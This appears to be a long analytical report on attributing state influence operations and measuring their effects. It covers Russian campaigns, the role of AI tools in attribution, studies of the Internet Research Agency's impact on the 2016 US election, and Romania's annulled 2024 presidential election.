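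Behavioral evidence connected some of the activity to a Russian organizer. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 identical or nearly identical comments accusing Zelensky and the United States of profiting from military aid. The comments matched templates from the Digital Army of Russia, a Telegram channel that distributes ready-made texts with instructions for posting them. This is good evidence that the accounts were following the channel's instructions, but volunteers who follow the channel could have posted the comments without any contact with an official.

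The contextual evidence supplied a motive and a link to Russian state media. The claims resembled official Russian messaging, state outlets repeated them, and activity rose after Zelensky's visit to the United States in December 2023. Part of this evidence is circular, because the analysts had classified incidents as pro-Kremlin by their themes and the channels that carried them, which guaranteed that the themes would resemble the Kremlin's. The timing is more independent evidence, though sincere critics of aid to Ukraine would also have posted more around such a visit.

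The paper concluded with high confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. It gave a range because the evidence ruled out some roles but could not decide between others. State media supported the campaign, and its messages shifted with official rhetoric, which suggested that the government did more than tolerate it. Rogue officials seemed unlikely to be behind it, since the campaign openly served national aims and official channels promoted it. But the evidence included no payment records, contracts or internal orders, so it could not show that the government had commanded the operation.

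A range also makes high confidence easier to justify than a single stage does. Suppose an analyst gives a 10 percent chance that a campaign was state-encouraged, 45 percent that it was state-shaped, 40 percent that it was state-coordinated and 5 percent that the state ordered or ran it. No single stage reaches 50 percent, but the range "state-shaped to state-coordinated" reaches 85 percent. A newspaper that reported this as "state-coordinated, with high confidence" would more than double the probability the analyst gave that stage.

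The lower end of the authors' range has better support than the upper end. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for state coordination may be visible only to people with proprietary information, which they largely lacked. They inferred state support partly from the campaign's bots and infrastructure, but a private backer could also pay for those. They also use confidence levels inconsistently. The final assessment equates "high" with 80 percent or more, although the comparison scale in the same report labels that "very high". The conclusion describes the upper end of the range as "state-directed", a term that does not appear on the spectrum.

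### Contractors, copied methods and false flags

A network intruder needs tools and servers, which investigators can examine afterwards, and the tools may be rare. Duqu, an espionage program, shared key modules with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Because that code was not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain the same authors had written both. An influence operation needs little more than accounts and something to post, and its methods may not be distinctive.

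Genuine participants complicate the search further. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to promote a demonstration, which hundreds of real people had signed up to attend. Investigators can usually at least establish that a break-in took place, but in an influence operation they have to separate the originator from people who sincerely share the message. They often have to do this without police powers, because joining a public debate is not a crime.

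Microsoft's analysts call influence attribution "different in kind" from cyber attribution, which they say necessarily depends on technical signatures. But the 1998 investigation also needed evidence from outside the computers, which suggests the difference is one of degree. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments put more effort into finding a culprit when the damage is greater. This makes influence operations harder to attribute, because their damage is hard to establish.

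Contractors and other proxies put distance between a state and an operation. Pamment and Smith give the example of the Internet Research Agency, which Prigozhin allegedly owned. The Russian government did not own it, so Vladimir Putin could distance himself from its work, although the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or under its instructions. Phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" blur the difference between owning, paying for and approving of an operation.

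The same supplier may also serve several groups. The security company FireEye described "digital quartermasters" that provided the same software to a range of affiliated hacking groups. In such a case, a shared tool is evidence of a shared supplier, but the groups using it may have different tasks. A shared name can also cover different activities. According to EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, people have used "Doppelganger" as a catch-all for many pro-Kremlin activities, some of which impersonate real news outlets while others invent new ones. DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) presents the work of a group that instead examined the systems, supply chains and infrastructure behind such operations. (FIMI is the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference.) EU DisinfoLab (2026), which convened the group, shares its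 attribution thresholds only with professionals who request access, so the public cannot check how much similarity it requires for an attribution.

A method is weak evidence of who ran an operation when many groups use it. Analysts often classify an operation's conduct with DISARM, a catalog of about 391 behaviors. Its entry for deceptively edited images covers the forged billboards of 2022 that made a Polish general appear to want western Ukraine, but it also covers many other fakes. The exact procedure, such as which files the forgers reused and the order in which particular accounts posted them, is more distinctive. Publishing it helps other investigators but also lets imitators copy it.

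A false flag is an operation designed to look like someone else's. Microsoft's analysts warn that states have run false-flag influence operations, and that several countries often have similar priorities, so even an honest reading of motives may point to the wrong country. Asking who benefits does little to prevent this mistake, because anyone planning a false flag would blame a plausible beneficiary.

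Clues about an attacker's language and working hours are also easy to fake. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish-language settings in an espionage program called Careto, which suggested that its authors spoke Spanish. Rid and Buchanan consider such clues worth collecting but relatively easy for a sophisticated attacker to plant. Edwards (2017) notes more generally that people can copy, alter or delete digital records, though disguising an attack completely is difficult. After the 2014 attack on Sony, experts doubted the US government's attribution to North Korea until the FBI provided more evidence.

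Investigators' expectations can make a false flag more effective. Palmertz, who helped develop the framework, warns of confirmation bias among analysts primed to find interference. In a hypothetical example from Rid and Buchanan, Saudi investigators discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without sufficient evidence, that Iran ordered it. Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if they are independent and at least one is hard to fake. Payments and long-established control of servers are harder to fake than themes or language.

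### Whether AI makes attribution harder

People who expect AI to make attribution harder assume that it removes the language errors that reveal foreign operators, lets operators vary their style, and makes it easy to imitate another group.

The first premise is well supported. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT for this purpose. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, Two Six Technologies' analysis of thousands of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, reports that the pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages in 2026, up from two in 2024. The company thinks they were probably using AI to translate, but it inferred this from the posts, without access to the operators' tools. Investigators have probably lost little. Only 24 percent of the 59 reports Pamment and Smith examined used linguistic analysis, and good translators could remove such errors before AI.

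AI's effect on the second premise depends on which pattern an investigator uses. In the corruption campaign, AI could have reworded the 19 comments so that none resembled the Russian templates, which would have removed the best behavioral clue. Rewording would not have changed the intervals between reposts or the forwarding links back to one channel. Operators can also disguise timing without AI. Two Six Technologies found that the accounts had halved their posting volume and slowed down, and that more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would.

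The company's models could still pick out covert accounts, with an average precision of 86 percent, so about one flag in seven was wrong. But the study left out accounts that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China, and those might be the hardest to find. Identifying who runs a covert account is also harder than finding it. The company declined to attribute any of the campaigns to a government, because various sympathizers could have run them with or without orders.

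Easy imitation would do more damage than the other two, because it could create evidence against the wrong party. A clue about style changes the odds in the same way as a detector's flag. Suppose a style appears in 80 percent of the suspected group's operations and 4 percent of other people's. Finding it multiplies the odds that the group was responsible by 80 / 4 = 20, so an investigator who started at 1 to 4 would reach 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If imitators raise the 4 percent to 40 percent, the same clue only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

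There is little direct evidence for this premise, however. The accounts in the X study hid their origin, which is different from posing as a rival state's operators. AI can copy a group's prose, pictures and voices, but it does not provide the group's old accounts, servers or bank transfers. An imitator of Storm-1516 would have needed some of the accounts that researchers had already linked to the network, or convincing substitutes.

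The main reply to the argument is that using AI also creates new evidence in provider records, as it did in the Burke Institute case. Those records may even supply what the corruption investigators lacked. Russian operators in Latin America, for example, used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Such reports can show who supervised the work, which is hard to learn from public posts. Anthropic also relied on records of its model's use when it attributed a 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

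AI companies have no usage records when operators run an open-weight model privately, and the records they do have can mislead. For example, a careful impostor could write prompts in Russian to appear Russian-speaking, although this would be worth doing only if the impostor expected the company to look. For now, AI weakens the clues in text and style that outside researchers partly rely on, while giving the companies that run the models new evidence that others cannot easily check.

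Operators' habits still leave outsiders one kind of trace. Two Six Technologies found that operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns instead of having AI create large numbers of new ones. One account, created in 2024 with a profile placing it in the United States, later shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister during the country's elections. Its history lets a researcher connect campaigns without any company's help, but operators could remove that clue by using new accounts for each campaign. Two Six Technologies suggests that they may lack the skill to do this with AI agents, or that X's defenses may be stopping them.

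## Measuring the effect: the Russian campaign of 2016

Investigators worked out years ago who interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, but researchers still disagree about whether the interference changed the result. *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) recounts the findings of the federal investigation led by special counsel Robert Mueller, who concluded that the Russian government had interfered "in sweeping and systematic fashion". Mueller indicted 13 Russians connected with the Internet Research Agency, including Prigozhin. By early 2016 the agency's fake American accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and other platforms were favoring Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. Mueller also indicted Russian military officers for stealing emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who ran Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks published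 many of them.

People wrote the Internet Research Agency's posts without generative AI, so the dispute is only about effect. Researchers have measured the effect of the posts far better than the effect of the stolen emails, but the best argument that Russia decided the election rests mostly on the emails.

### From a post to a result

To change an election, a post has to appear on voters' screens, and some of those voters have to notice it and change their minds because of it. They then have to vote differently, or stay home, in places where the race is close enough for that to matter. Researchers need separate data to measure each of these steps.

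| Step | Data needed | Data available for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | A list of the operation's accounts and posts | Lists that the platforms compiled |
| Exposure | A record of the posts each user's screen displayed | Company totals; estimates based on the accounts people followed |
| Attention | Time spent on a post, or whether the user remembers it | Likes, shares and replies |
| Belief | The same people's views before and after, and those of similar people who never saw the posts | Two survey panels of Twitter users, one of them from 2017 |
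| Vote | How those people voted, or whether they did | One panel's survey answers |
| Result | The size of the shift in each decisive state | Official margins, but little on whom the posts reached there |

People often use evidence about one step to support a claim about a later one. Jamieson (2019), in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, describes a Facebook post that drew 723,750 engagements by asking users to "like and share" if they thought veterans should get benefits before refugees. Those engagements show that many people noticed the post, but they don't show that it changed minds, because the people most likely to click were those who already agreed with it.

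The most quoted figure, 126 million people, measures only possible exposure. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that this many users could have seen the agency's content over two years. Jamieson writes that 126 million Americans "were exposed" to it, which is a stronger claim. The figure counts someone who might have scrolled past one post the same as someone whose feed was full of them. Twitter's figure of 288 million is not comparable because it counts views rather than people, over two and a half months.

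In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated exposure on Twitter in a way that is easier to compare with Facebook's estimate. They found that 63 percent of their survey respondents had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election. About 51 million American adults used Twitter, so 63 percent of them would be 32 million people. Facebook had about 3.5 times as many American users, so the same percentage there would be about 112 million people, close to the company's own figure.

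The number of people exposed can mean little, because a tenth of the respondents in the study received 98 percent of the exposures. If the same was true of all American users, about 5 million people received nearly all the exposures and the other 27 million shared the remaining 2 percent. Based on the paper's totals, those 27 million saw roughly 17 posts each in eight months.

Even an exact count of exposed people would not reveal the effect, because the count would be the same whether or not the posts decided the election. Suppose the posts made one in every thousand of Facebook's 126 million switch from Clinton to Trump. About a tenth of the country's voters lived in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the three states that decided the election, so about 13,000 of the switchers would have lived there. Trump won those states by about 78,000 votes in all. Each switch narrows the gap between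 the candidates by two votes, so at least 39,000 switchers would have been needed to change the outcome. The posts would therefore not have changed it at one in a thousand, but would have at five in a thousand, or about 63,000 switchers in those states.

### Two studies of Twitter users

Eady and colleagues had the right data partly by luck. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in three waves, beginning in April 2016 and ending just before the election, and afterwards asked whether and how they had voted. The respondents had shared their Twitter names, so the researchers could collect every post from the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all. Twitter then gave outsiders much better access to data than X does now, which made this possible. When Twitter later identified the agency's accounts, the researchers could look for those accounts' posts in the feeds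 they had already saved.

One percent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70 percent of all exposure to the agency's posts. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent received none of these posts on any day. The average respondent received about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents did. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so the posts reached many people who had never followed a Russian account.

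The researchers compared how much each person's views changed over the campaign with how many of the agency's posts appeared in their feed. They asked about eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on scales from 0 to 100, and about how far apart the candidates seemed. People with more exposure had not moved toward Trump's positions, and they did not see the candidates as further apart.

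To measure the effect on votes, the researchers counted people who had moved from Clinton to Trump and subtracted those who had moved the other way. They estimated that exposure had changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, slightly in Clinton's favor. The 90 percent interval ran from −1.15 to 0.78, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A broader measure, which also counted people who stayed home or chose a third party, gave −0.4.

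Joshua Tucker, a co-author, told Hendrix that the exposure figures are upper limits. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person saw. Someone who follows 10,000 accounts and logs in once a month sees almost none of their posts. Counting potential exposure makes the agency's reach look larger than it was, but it also makes an effect harder to find, because random error in a measure of exposure usually weakens its apparent relationship to other variables.

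The people most exposed to the posts were also the least able to show an effect, because a strong Republican who already preferred Trump in April could not switch to him by November. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have differed if the posts had reached other people. People also choose whom to follow, so exposure was not random and the study cannot prove or exclude a causal effect. A proper experiment would have assigned voters at random to receive Russian propaganda, which would have been unethical. Tucker pointed out that it was also impossible, because researchers learned about the campaign only after the election. Researchers who study AI persuasion can run randomized experiments, but with messages they write or commission themselves.

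An earlier study also found no effect. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov had conducted the surveys in October and November 2017 for another project, and Twitter supplied a nonpublic list of the agency's accounts. Interacting with the agency included liking or retweeting one of its posts, or following somebody who mentioned one of its accounts. People who had interacted with the agency did not differ significantly from those who had not on any of six outcomes, including hostility toward the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts they followed.

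Only 44 people had their first interaction between the two surveys, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 others. They also compared 213 people who had interacted with 1,017 who had not over a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, and again detected no effect. But for that period they had only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Twitter had already suspended many of the agency's accounts in early 2017, cutting the number active each day from about 300 to 100. Bail and colleagues say they could not determine whether the agency had influenced the 2016 election.

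The two studies agree on who encountered the agency's posts. Bail and colleagues found that the best predictor of encountering them was a feed dominated by the person's own party, followed by interest in politics. People who fit this description rarely change sides. This pattern of exposure is probably the most useful finding in either study, because it depends less on sample size than the estimates of effect do.

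### No effect found and no effect

A study can fail to find an effect because there was none or because the study was too small to detect it. Suppose researchers randomly assign voters to two equal groups and show one group an operation's posts, and about half of each group votes for a given candidate. Chance alone will make the two shares differ a little. With n people in each group, the typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is √(0.5 / n).

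Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. To meet both requirements, the true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second). Solving for the size of each group gives

n = 0.5 × (2.8 / d)².

For a change of 1 point, d is 0.01 and n is 0.5 × 280², or about 39,000.

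| True change in vote share | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.4 points | 245,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. Including people who never saw the posts therefore increases the sample needed. If only one person in ten in the first group sees the posts, the average effect falls to a tenth and the required sample rises a hundredfold.

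The 0.4-point row is roughly the shift that would have reversed the 2016 election. Trump won Michigan by 0.23 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.77, and Clinton needed all three. If the same share of voters had switched from Trump to Clinton in every state, half of Wisconsin's margin, or just under 0.4 points, would have been enough.

Bail and colleagues could not have reliably detected a small effect. A simple comparison of 44 people with 1,106 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.43 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Few political messages of any kind change people's answers that much in a month. With 213 people who had interacted with the agency, the difference needed falls to about 0.21.

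Eady and colleagues did better because they followed the same people over time, and most people's preferences did not change. Their interval implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, so they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of roughly 1.6 points among Twitter users. Only 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so Twitter users would have had to move by nearly 2 points for the agency's Twitter posts alone to move the whole electorate by 0.4 points. The upper end of the interval is only 0.78 points, so unless some hidden bias concealed a large effect, those posts alone did not elect Trump.

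The paper's own comparison is less convincing. It reports that the change was below 0.7 points in 95 percent of simulations, and that Trump's closest victory was Wisconsin, by 0.77. But Wisconsin was the widest of the three decisive margins, and a switch of 0.4 points would have closed it. The paper also cites experiments on political advertising as a likely upper limit for the effect of the agency's posts. Those experiments put the change in vote choice at around 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Political scientists call such effects minimal, but a 0.7-point change across the whole electorate would have been almost double what Clinton needed.

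The Twitter result cannot simply be extended to Facebook, which had 3.5 times as many users as Twitter. A shift of about half a point among Facebook's users could have moved the electorate by 0.4 points, and Eady and colleagues could not rule out a half-point shift among Twitter's users. There is no evidence that this happened on Facebook, but nobody outside the company had the data to run the same study there.

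Equivalence testing is a more careful way to report a null result. Researchers choose a bound and test whether the data rule out effects larger than that. Eady and colleagues ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes measuring issue positions and perceptions of the candidates. If the standard deviation on a 100-point issue scale were 30, the bound would be 6 points, so the test excludes large changes in opinion but not small ones.

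Readers often miss this distinction. The *Columbia Journalism Review* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as finding that "no credible evidence exists that exposure to fake news changed the outcome". He did not claim to have shown that the outcome was unaffected. When the 2023 study appeared, some commentators cited it as proof that the Russians had not interfered at all. Tucker called this a complete misinterpretation, since the study starts from the fact that they did.

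### What happened when the trolls took a day off

Without an experiment, researchers can look for something that changed the amount of trolling for reasons unrelated to American politics. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) uses Russian public holidays, when the agency's English-language tweets fell by about 35 percent. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the implied chance of a Republican victory was about 0.9 points lower on Russian holidays than on surrounding days, and the Democrats' chance was about 1 point higher. Odds on the Iowa Electronic Markets moved the same way. American holidays had no such effect.

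If a one-third drop in trolling lowered Republican odds by one point, then by simple proportion, ending it entirely would have lowered them by about three. Almond and colleagues mention this extrapolation but do not rely on it. The trolls probably took the day off from Facebook and Instagram too, so tweets alone may not explain the change in odds.

The study has the advantage of covering indirect effects, such as a troll's claim that spreads by word of mouth. But betting odds measure what traders expect, and a 1-point change in the chance of winning is not a 1-point change in votes. The betting analysis also covers only 15 holidays, in a period that began in November 2014, so unrelated news on a few of them could have produced the pattern. An even bigger problem is that the latest of these holidays was Russia Day, June 12, 2016, before either party had formally nominated its candidate. The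 researchers had to drop the next one, November 4, 2016, because they lacked complete data after it. So the finding has no direct bearing on the autumn campaign, when the agency's tweets reached the most people.

### The stolen emails

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-founder of FactCheck.org, has made the fullest case that Russia decided the election. In a 2018 interview with PBS NewsHour, she called it "highly probable", though not certain. She called her case about the trolls tentative because nobody knows whether their posts reached the right voters in the three decisive states. Her argument about the stolen emails does not depend on the trolls' reach, because the emails reached voters through ordinary news coverage.

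She starts from research that she and her colleagues did on the 2000 and 2008 elections, which found that a candidate loses some votes when negative messages about them outweigh those about their opponent. The shift is small, but voters were unusually open to such shifts in 2016, when up to one in eight were still undecided as election day approached.

Jamieson's main example is October 7, 2016. At 3 p.m. the US government announced that Russia had directed the theft of the emails. At about 4:05 the *Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted of groping women. At 4:32 WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. In her lecture *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited US Media in 2016* (2018), Jamieson argued that without the WikiLeaks release, the Sunday talk shows would have had two subjects, both bad for Trump. Instead they set the tape against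 revelations about Clinton, and the announcement about Russia almost disappeared.

WikiLeaks kept releasing emails through October, and reporters kept treating them as news. Some questions in the last two presidential debates also came from the emails. In one debate, the moderator asked Clinton about a paid speech in which she had said she dreamed of "open trade and open borders". The quotation left out the rest of the sentence, which mentioned green and sustainable energy. Clinton said she had been talking about energy, but Jamieson argued that this sounded like an excuse because viewers had not heard the rest. The shortened version would have alarmed voters already worried about immigration.

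Jamieson told her audience that making the causal link was "highly problematic", and that the effects of communication are usually small and fade quickly unless something reinforces them. She argues that the steady supply of emails for a month countered this fading. Voters' behavior fits her account (for example, late deciders in the decisive states favored Trump), but it also fits several others.

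The most serious rival cause is the letter that James Comey, the FBI director, sent to Congress on October 28, saying the bureau was again looking into Clinton's use of a private email server. IBTimes UK's *Hillary Clinton would be president were it not for Comey email probe* quotes Sam Wang, of the Princeton Election Consortium, who estimated that the letter moved opinion four points toward Trump and that about half of the change lasted. Two points would have been more than enough to change the result in all three states. However, a before-and-after comparison also attributes to the letter the effect of anything else that moved voters in the same days.

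The letter and the leaks were also both stories about Clinton's emails, and many voters may not have kept them apart. Gilmour's *Here's how much WikiLeaks hurt Clinton* reports an analysis by the polling site FiveThirtyEight, which found that the two subjects had dominated the same month. The site's founder, Nate Silver, thought Comey's letter had a large and measurable effect, but he found the effect of WikiLeaks harder to judge because it was "drip-drip-drip" (quoted in Mediaite's *Nate Silver*). Losing votes gradually does not produce the visible break in the polls that a sudden loss of the same size would.

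Jamieson's partial reply is that Clinton's press coverage became more negative after October 7 but before Comey's letter, so the letter cannot explain that change. This supports the claim that the leaks altered the news, but the link from news coverage to votes still rests on evidence from other elections. Jamieson also raised the possibility that a forged Russian document had influenced Comey's handling of the investigation, which would make Russia partly responsible for his effect on the election. In 2018 she treated this as unconfirmed.

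Other critics doubt that any campaign event matters much. *Cyberwar*, a New York Journal of Books review of Jamieson's book, describes the view that elections mostly follow "fundamentals", the conditions that let forecasters predict a result before the campaign starts. On that view, everything in the 2016 campaign, including the tape, the emails and the Russians, together moved the popular vote by roughly a third of a point. This is a good reason to doubt that the leaks had a large effect, but it does not show that they were too small to matter, because a third of a point is close to the 0.4 points that would have changed the winner.

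Eady and colleagues' method would not work for the leaked emails. They could look for an effect of the agency's posts because some people's feeds were full of them and most people's had hardly any. The emails were on every network for a month, and few voters can have heard nothing about them, so there is no comparable unexposed group. Partly for this reason, Tucker made no claim about the leaks, and he thinks nobody can know what decided the election.

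Some effects of the theft are much easier to establish. In July 2016, just before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks published emails in which party officials appeared to favor Clinton over Bernie Sanders. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who chaired the Democratic National Committee, resigned within days. The link is clear because one person made the decision and the reason was public.

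## Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024, two days before the runoff. The court acted on its own initiative and took up a question similar to whether Russian interference decided the 2016 US election, which nobody had to rule on.

### Twelve days

Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round on November 24 with 22.94 percent, or more than two million votes. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that he had skipped the main television debates, called Vladimir Putin a patriot and said his campaign had cost "not a single penny". Elena Lasconi, a pro-EU mayor, came second. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, once the favorite, finished third with 19.15 percent, fewer than 3,000 votes behind her.

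The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. After a complaint by a losing candidate, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount. On November 28 President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence, which announced that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. It did not name the candidate, but it was clearly referring to Georgescu. On December 2 the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes the council had discussed. On December 6 the judges unanimously annulled the entire election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff.

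### The intelligence notes

Most of the declassified material concerned TikTok. According to the Wilson Center, one note described 797 accounts created in 2016 that had recently become active again in support of Georgescu, and another 25,000 that became active two weeks before the vote. One account had paid influencers $381,000. The agencies suspected a "state actor" and a skilled marketing firm, but did not directly accuse Russia of trying to swing the election.

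The Romanian Intelligence Service (2024), the domestic agency, claimed that the coordinated campaign "managed to ensure [Georgescu's] victory" in the first round. Its evidence was that he rose in the polls as the TikTok campaign intensified, from below 1 percent in the week to November 5 to 6.2 percent in mid-November and 10.6 percent on November 20 and 21.

This is a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the one used to blame James Comey's letter for Hillary Clinton's defeat. A candidate who is gaining supporters also gains views, so his popularity could have caused some of the TikTok activity. The last poll also showed him with less than half of his eventual vote. Either many people decided in the final three days or the polls had been missing his supporters all along, in which case his support rose more slowly than the polls suggest.

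Outside researchers confirmed some of the coordination. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok* (2024) found that Telegram had served as an unofficial command hub for the campaign. That is good evidence of organization, but volunteers can organize on Telegram too. VSquare, a group of investigative journalists, describes part of the campaign's network as activists with genuine accounts. In 2025 VSquare reported that Georgescu's main backer had been formally accused of buying votes, and that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence the intelligence service had alluded to.

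### The Court's reasons

The judges wrote that a campaign had misinformed voters and promoted one candidate through the "abusive exploitation of social media algorithms" (translated in Ragone 2026, *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round*). The candidate's videos lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising. He had also declared zero campaign spending, which the intelligence notes contradicted.

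The judges also objected to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". They identified no AI system or AI-made post, so the phrase may refer only to TikTok's recommendation algorithm. The ruling contains less evidence of AI involvement than a fact-checker collected in a day about the Talarico videos, though people often cite the case as an election annulled because of AI.

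The Court's ruling does not mention Russia. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) says that the Court considered the annulment necessary because of foreign interference. The judges relied on notes from the foreign intelligence service, among others, and invoked national sovereignty, but the breaches they listed concerned promotion, labeling and money.

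The undeclared money is the best-supported of these grounds, because anyone with the payment records can compare them with the candidate's declaration of zero campaign spending. But payments by a supporter don't prove that the candidate knew about them.

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the accusations were unsubstantiated and that he had had no chance to refute them. The court declared his application inadmissible in February 2025, mainly because the European Convention's right to free elections applies to choosing a legislature, not a president like Romania's. The court did not consider whether the evidence justified the annulment.

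### Who paid the influencers

A mainstream Romanian party seems to have run one of the campaigns in the declassified files. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs listed about 130 TikTok accounts that posted under the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"), mostly without marking the videos as paid. The influencers followed a script about the qualities a president should have.

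In December 2024 the Romanian site Snoop.ro reported that the National Liberal Party (PNL) had paid for this campaign through an agency, Kensington Communication. Euronews (2024) put the campaign's size at about 130 influencers and 2.4 million views. Snoop's source was an unnamed person familiar with a tax authority investigation, which would be thin evidence by itself, but the agency's denial confirms much of the story. In Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington acknowledges running a PNL campaign on FameUp, a platform for hiring influencers. It says the campaign's hashtag was "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed it on the platform without the agency's involvement.

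There is therefore good evidence that the party paid, but it is unclear how its campaign came to help a rival. The script named no candidate, and some influencers wrote "Calin Georgescu" in the comments. Kensington said it would ask prosecutors to investigate whether the campaign had been diverted.

IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* goes too far in treating the PNL's campaign as the whole of Georgescu's TikTok campaign. The 130 influencers do not account for the 797 revived accounts or the 25,000 newer ones. Slides published by EDMO (2025), a European network of disinformation researchers, also name other funders on FameUp: the businessman Bogdan Peșchir and an agency of South African origin. Still, a ministry had included a domestically sponsored campaign in a file about a suspected foreign operation, and the judges had two days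 to notice this.

### What later inquiries added

The case for Russian involvement became much stronger in September 2025, nine months after the annulment. The prosecutor general, Alex Florența, announced that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the campaign. He said the companies had used nostalgic, conspiratorial, religious and alternative-medicine narratives since 2022.

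An analysis in the Green European Journal summarizes the prosecutors' report. The companies, which include AdNow, MGID, Geozo and AdsKeeper, allegedly built a network of more than 2,000 Facebook pages, cloned news sites and advertisements disguised as articles. The network first gathered audiences receptive to anti-government messages, then switched to supporting Georgescu closer to the vote.

The infrastructure predates Georgescu's rise, which supports the claim that companies linked to Russia ran an operation in his favor. This evidence does not establish whether the Russian state ordered the operation, since a company's registration in Russia does not show who gave its instructions. The prosecutors also found AI-generated content in the network, and Florența spoke of an "inflation" of AI-made messages online, but neither shows what share of the 2024 material AI produced.

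On the day of Florența's announcement, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial on charges of complicity in an attempted coup. The case concerns his alleged dealings with Horațiu Potra, described as a paramilitary leader, and a conviction would not show that the TikTok campaign won him votes.

TikTok has disputed parts of the official account. According to EDMO's slides, it denied allowing paid political content. In February 2026 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, which accuses the EU of censorship, released material from TikTok's submissions to the European Commission. In it, TikTok said it had neither found nor received evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. TikTok holds the account data, so its statement carries weight, but it was addressing a regulator that was investigating it. The statement also covers only one of the allegations.

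That investigation could resolve the disagreement, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, lets the Commission demand internal data. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the act in December 2024, and a spokesperson told the Green European Journal in 2026 that they were still open.

### The standard for annulling a vote

Seven weeks after the ruling, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The report starts from a rule in the Commission's own code of good practice that a court must be able to annul an election where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". The facts of the irregularities must be clearly established and raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. But the Commission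 rejects requiring proof that the result changed as "too high a hurdle".

National laws differ on how likely the effect must be.

| What a court must find about the result | Countries the Venice Commission gives as examples |
|---|---|
| Someone broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation, which is enough to presume a possible effect | Austria |
| The irregularities possibly affected the result | Estonia, Mexico, Serbia, South Korea |
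| The irregularities more likely than not affected the result | Norway, Romania |

The Commission reads Romanian law as requiring more than the international minimum. The judges asserted that the irregularities had distorted the vote, but did not try to show how likely those irregularities were to have changed the result.

Commentators have made the standard sound stricter than it is. The Green European Journal writes that irregularities must be shown to have directly affected the outcome, and Ragone writes that their impact must be decisive, but the Commission refused to set that requirement. APADOR-CH's *Venice Commission*, from a Romanian human rights group, says that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The group inferred this from the report. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) makes clear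 that the Commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case.

Some of the procedural conditions are nevertheless hard to reconcile with what happened. A court that acts on its own initiative should explain what evidence convinced it, and the affected candidates should be able to submit evidence and arguments. The decision should not rest solely on classified intelligence. Iohannis's declassification may have technically met this last condition, but the notes gave the agencies' conclusions, and the public could not check most of the underlying records.

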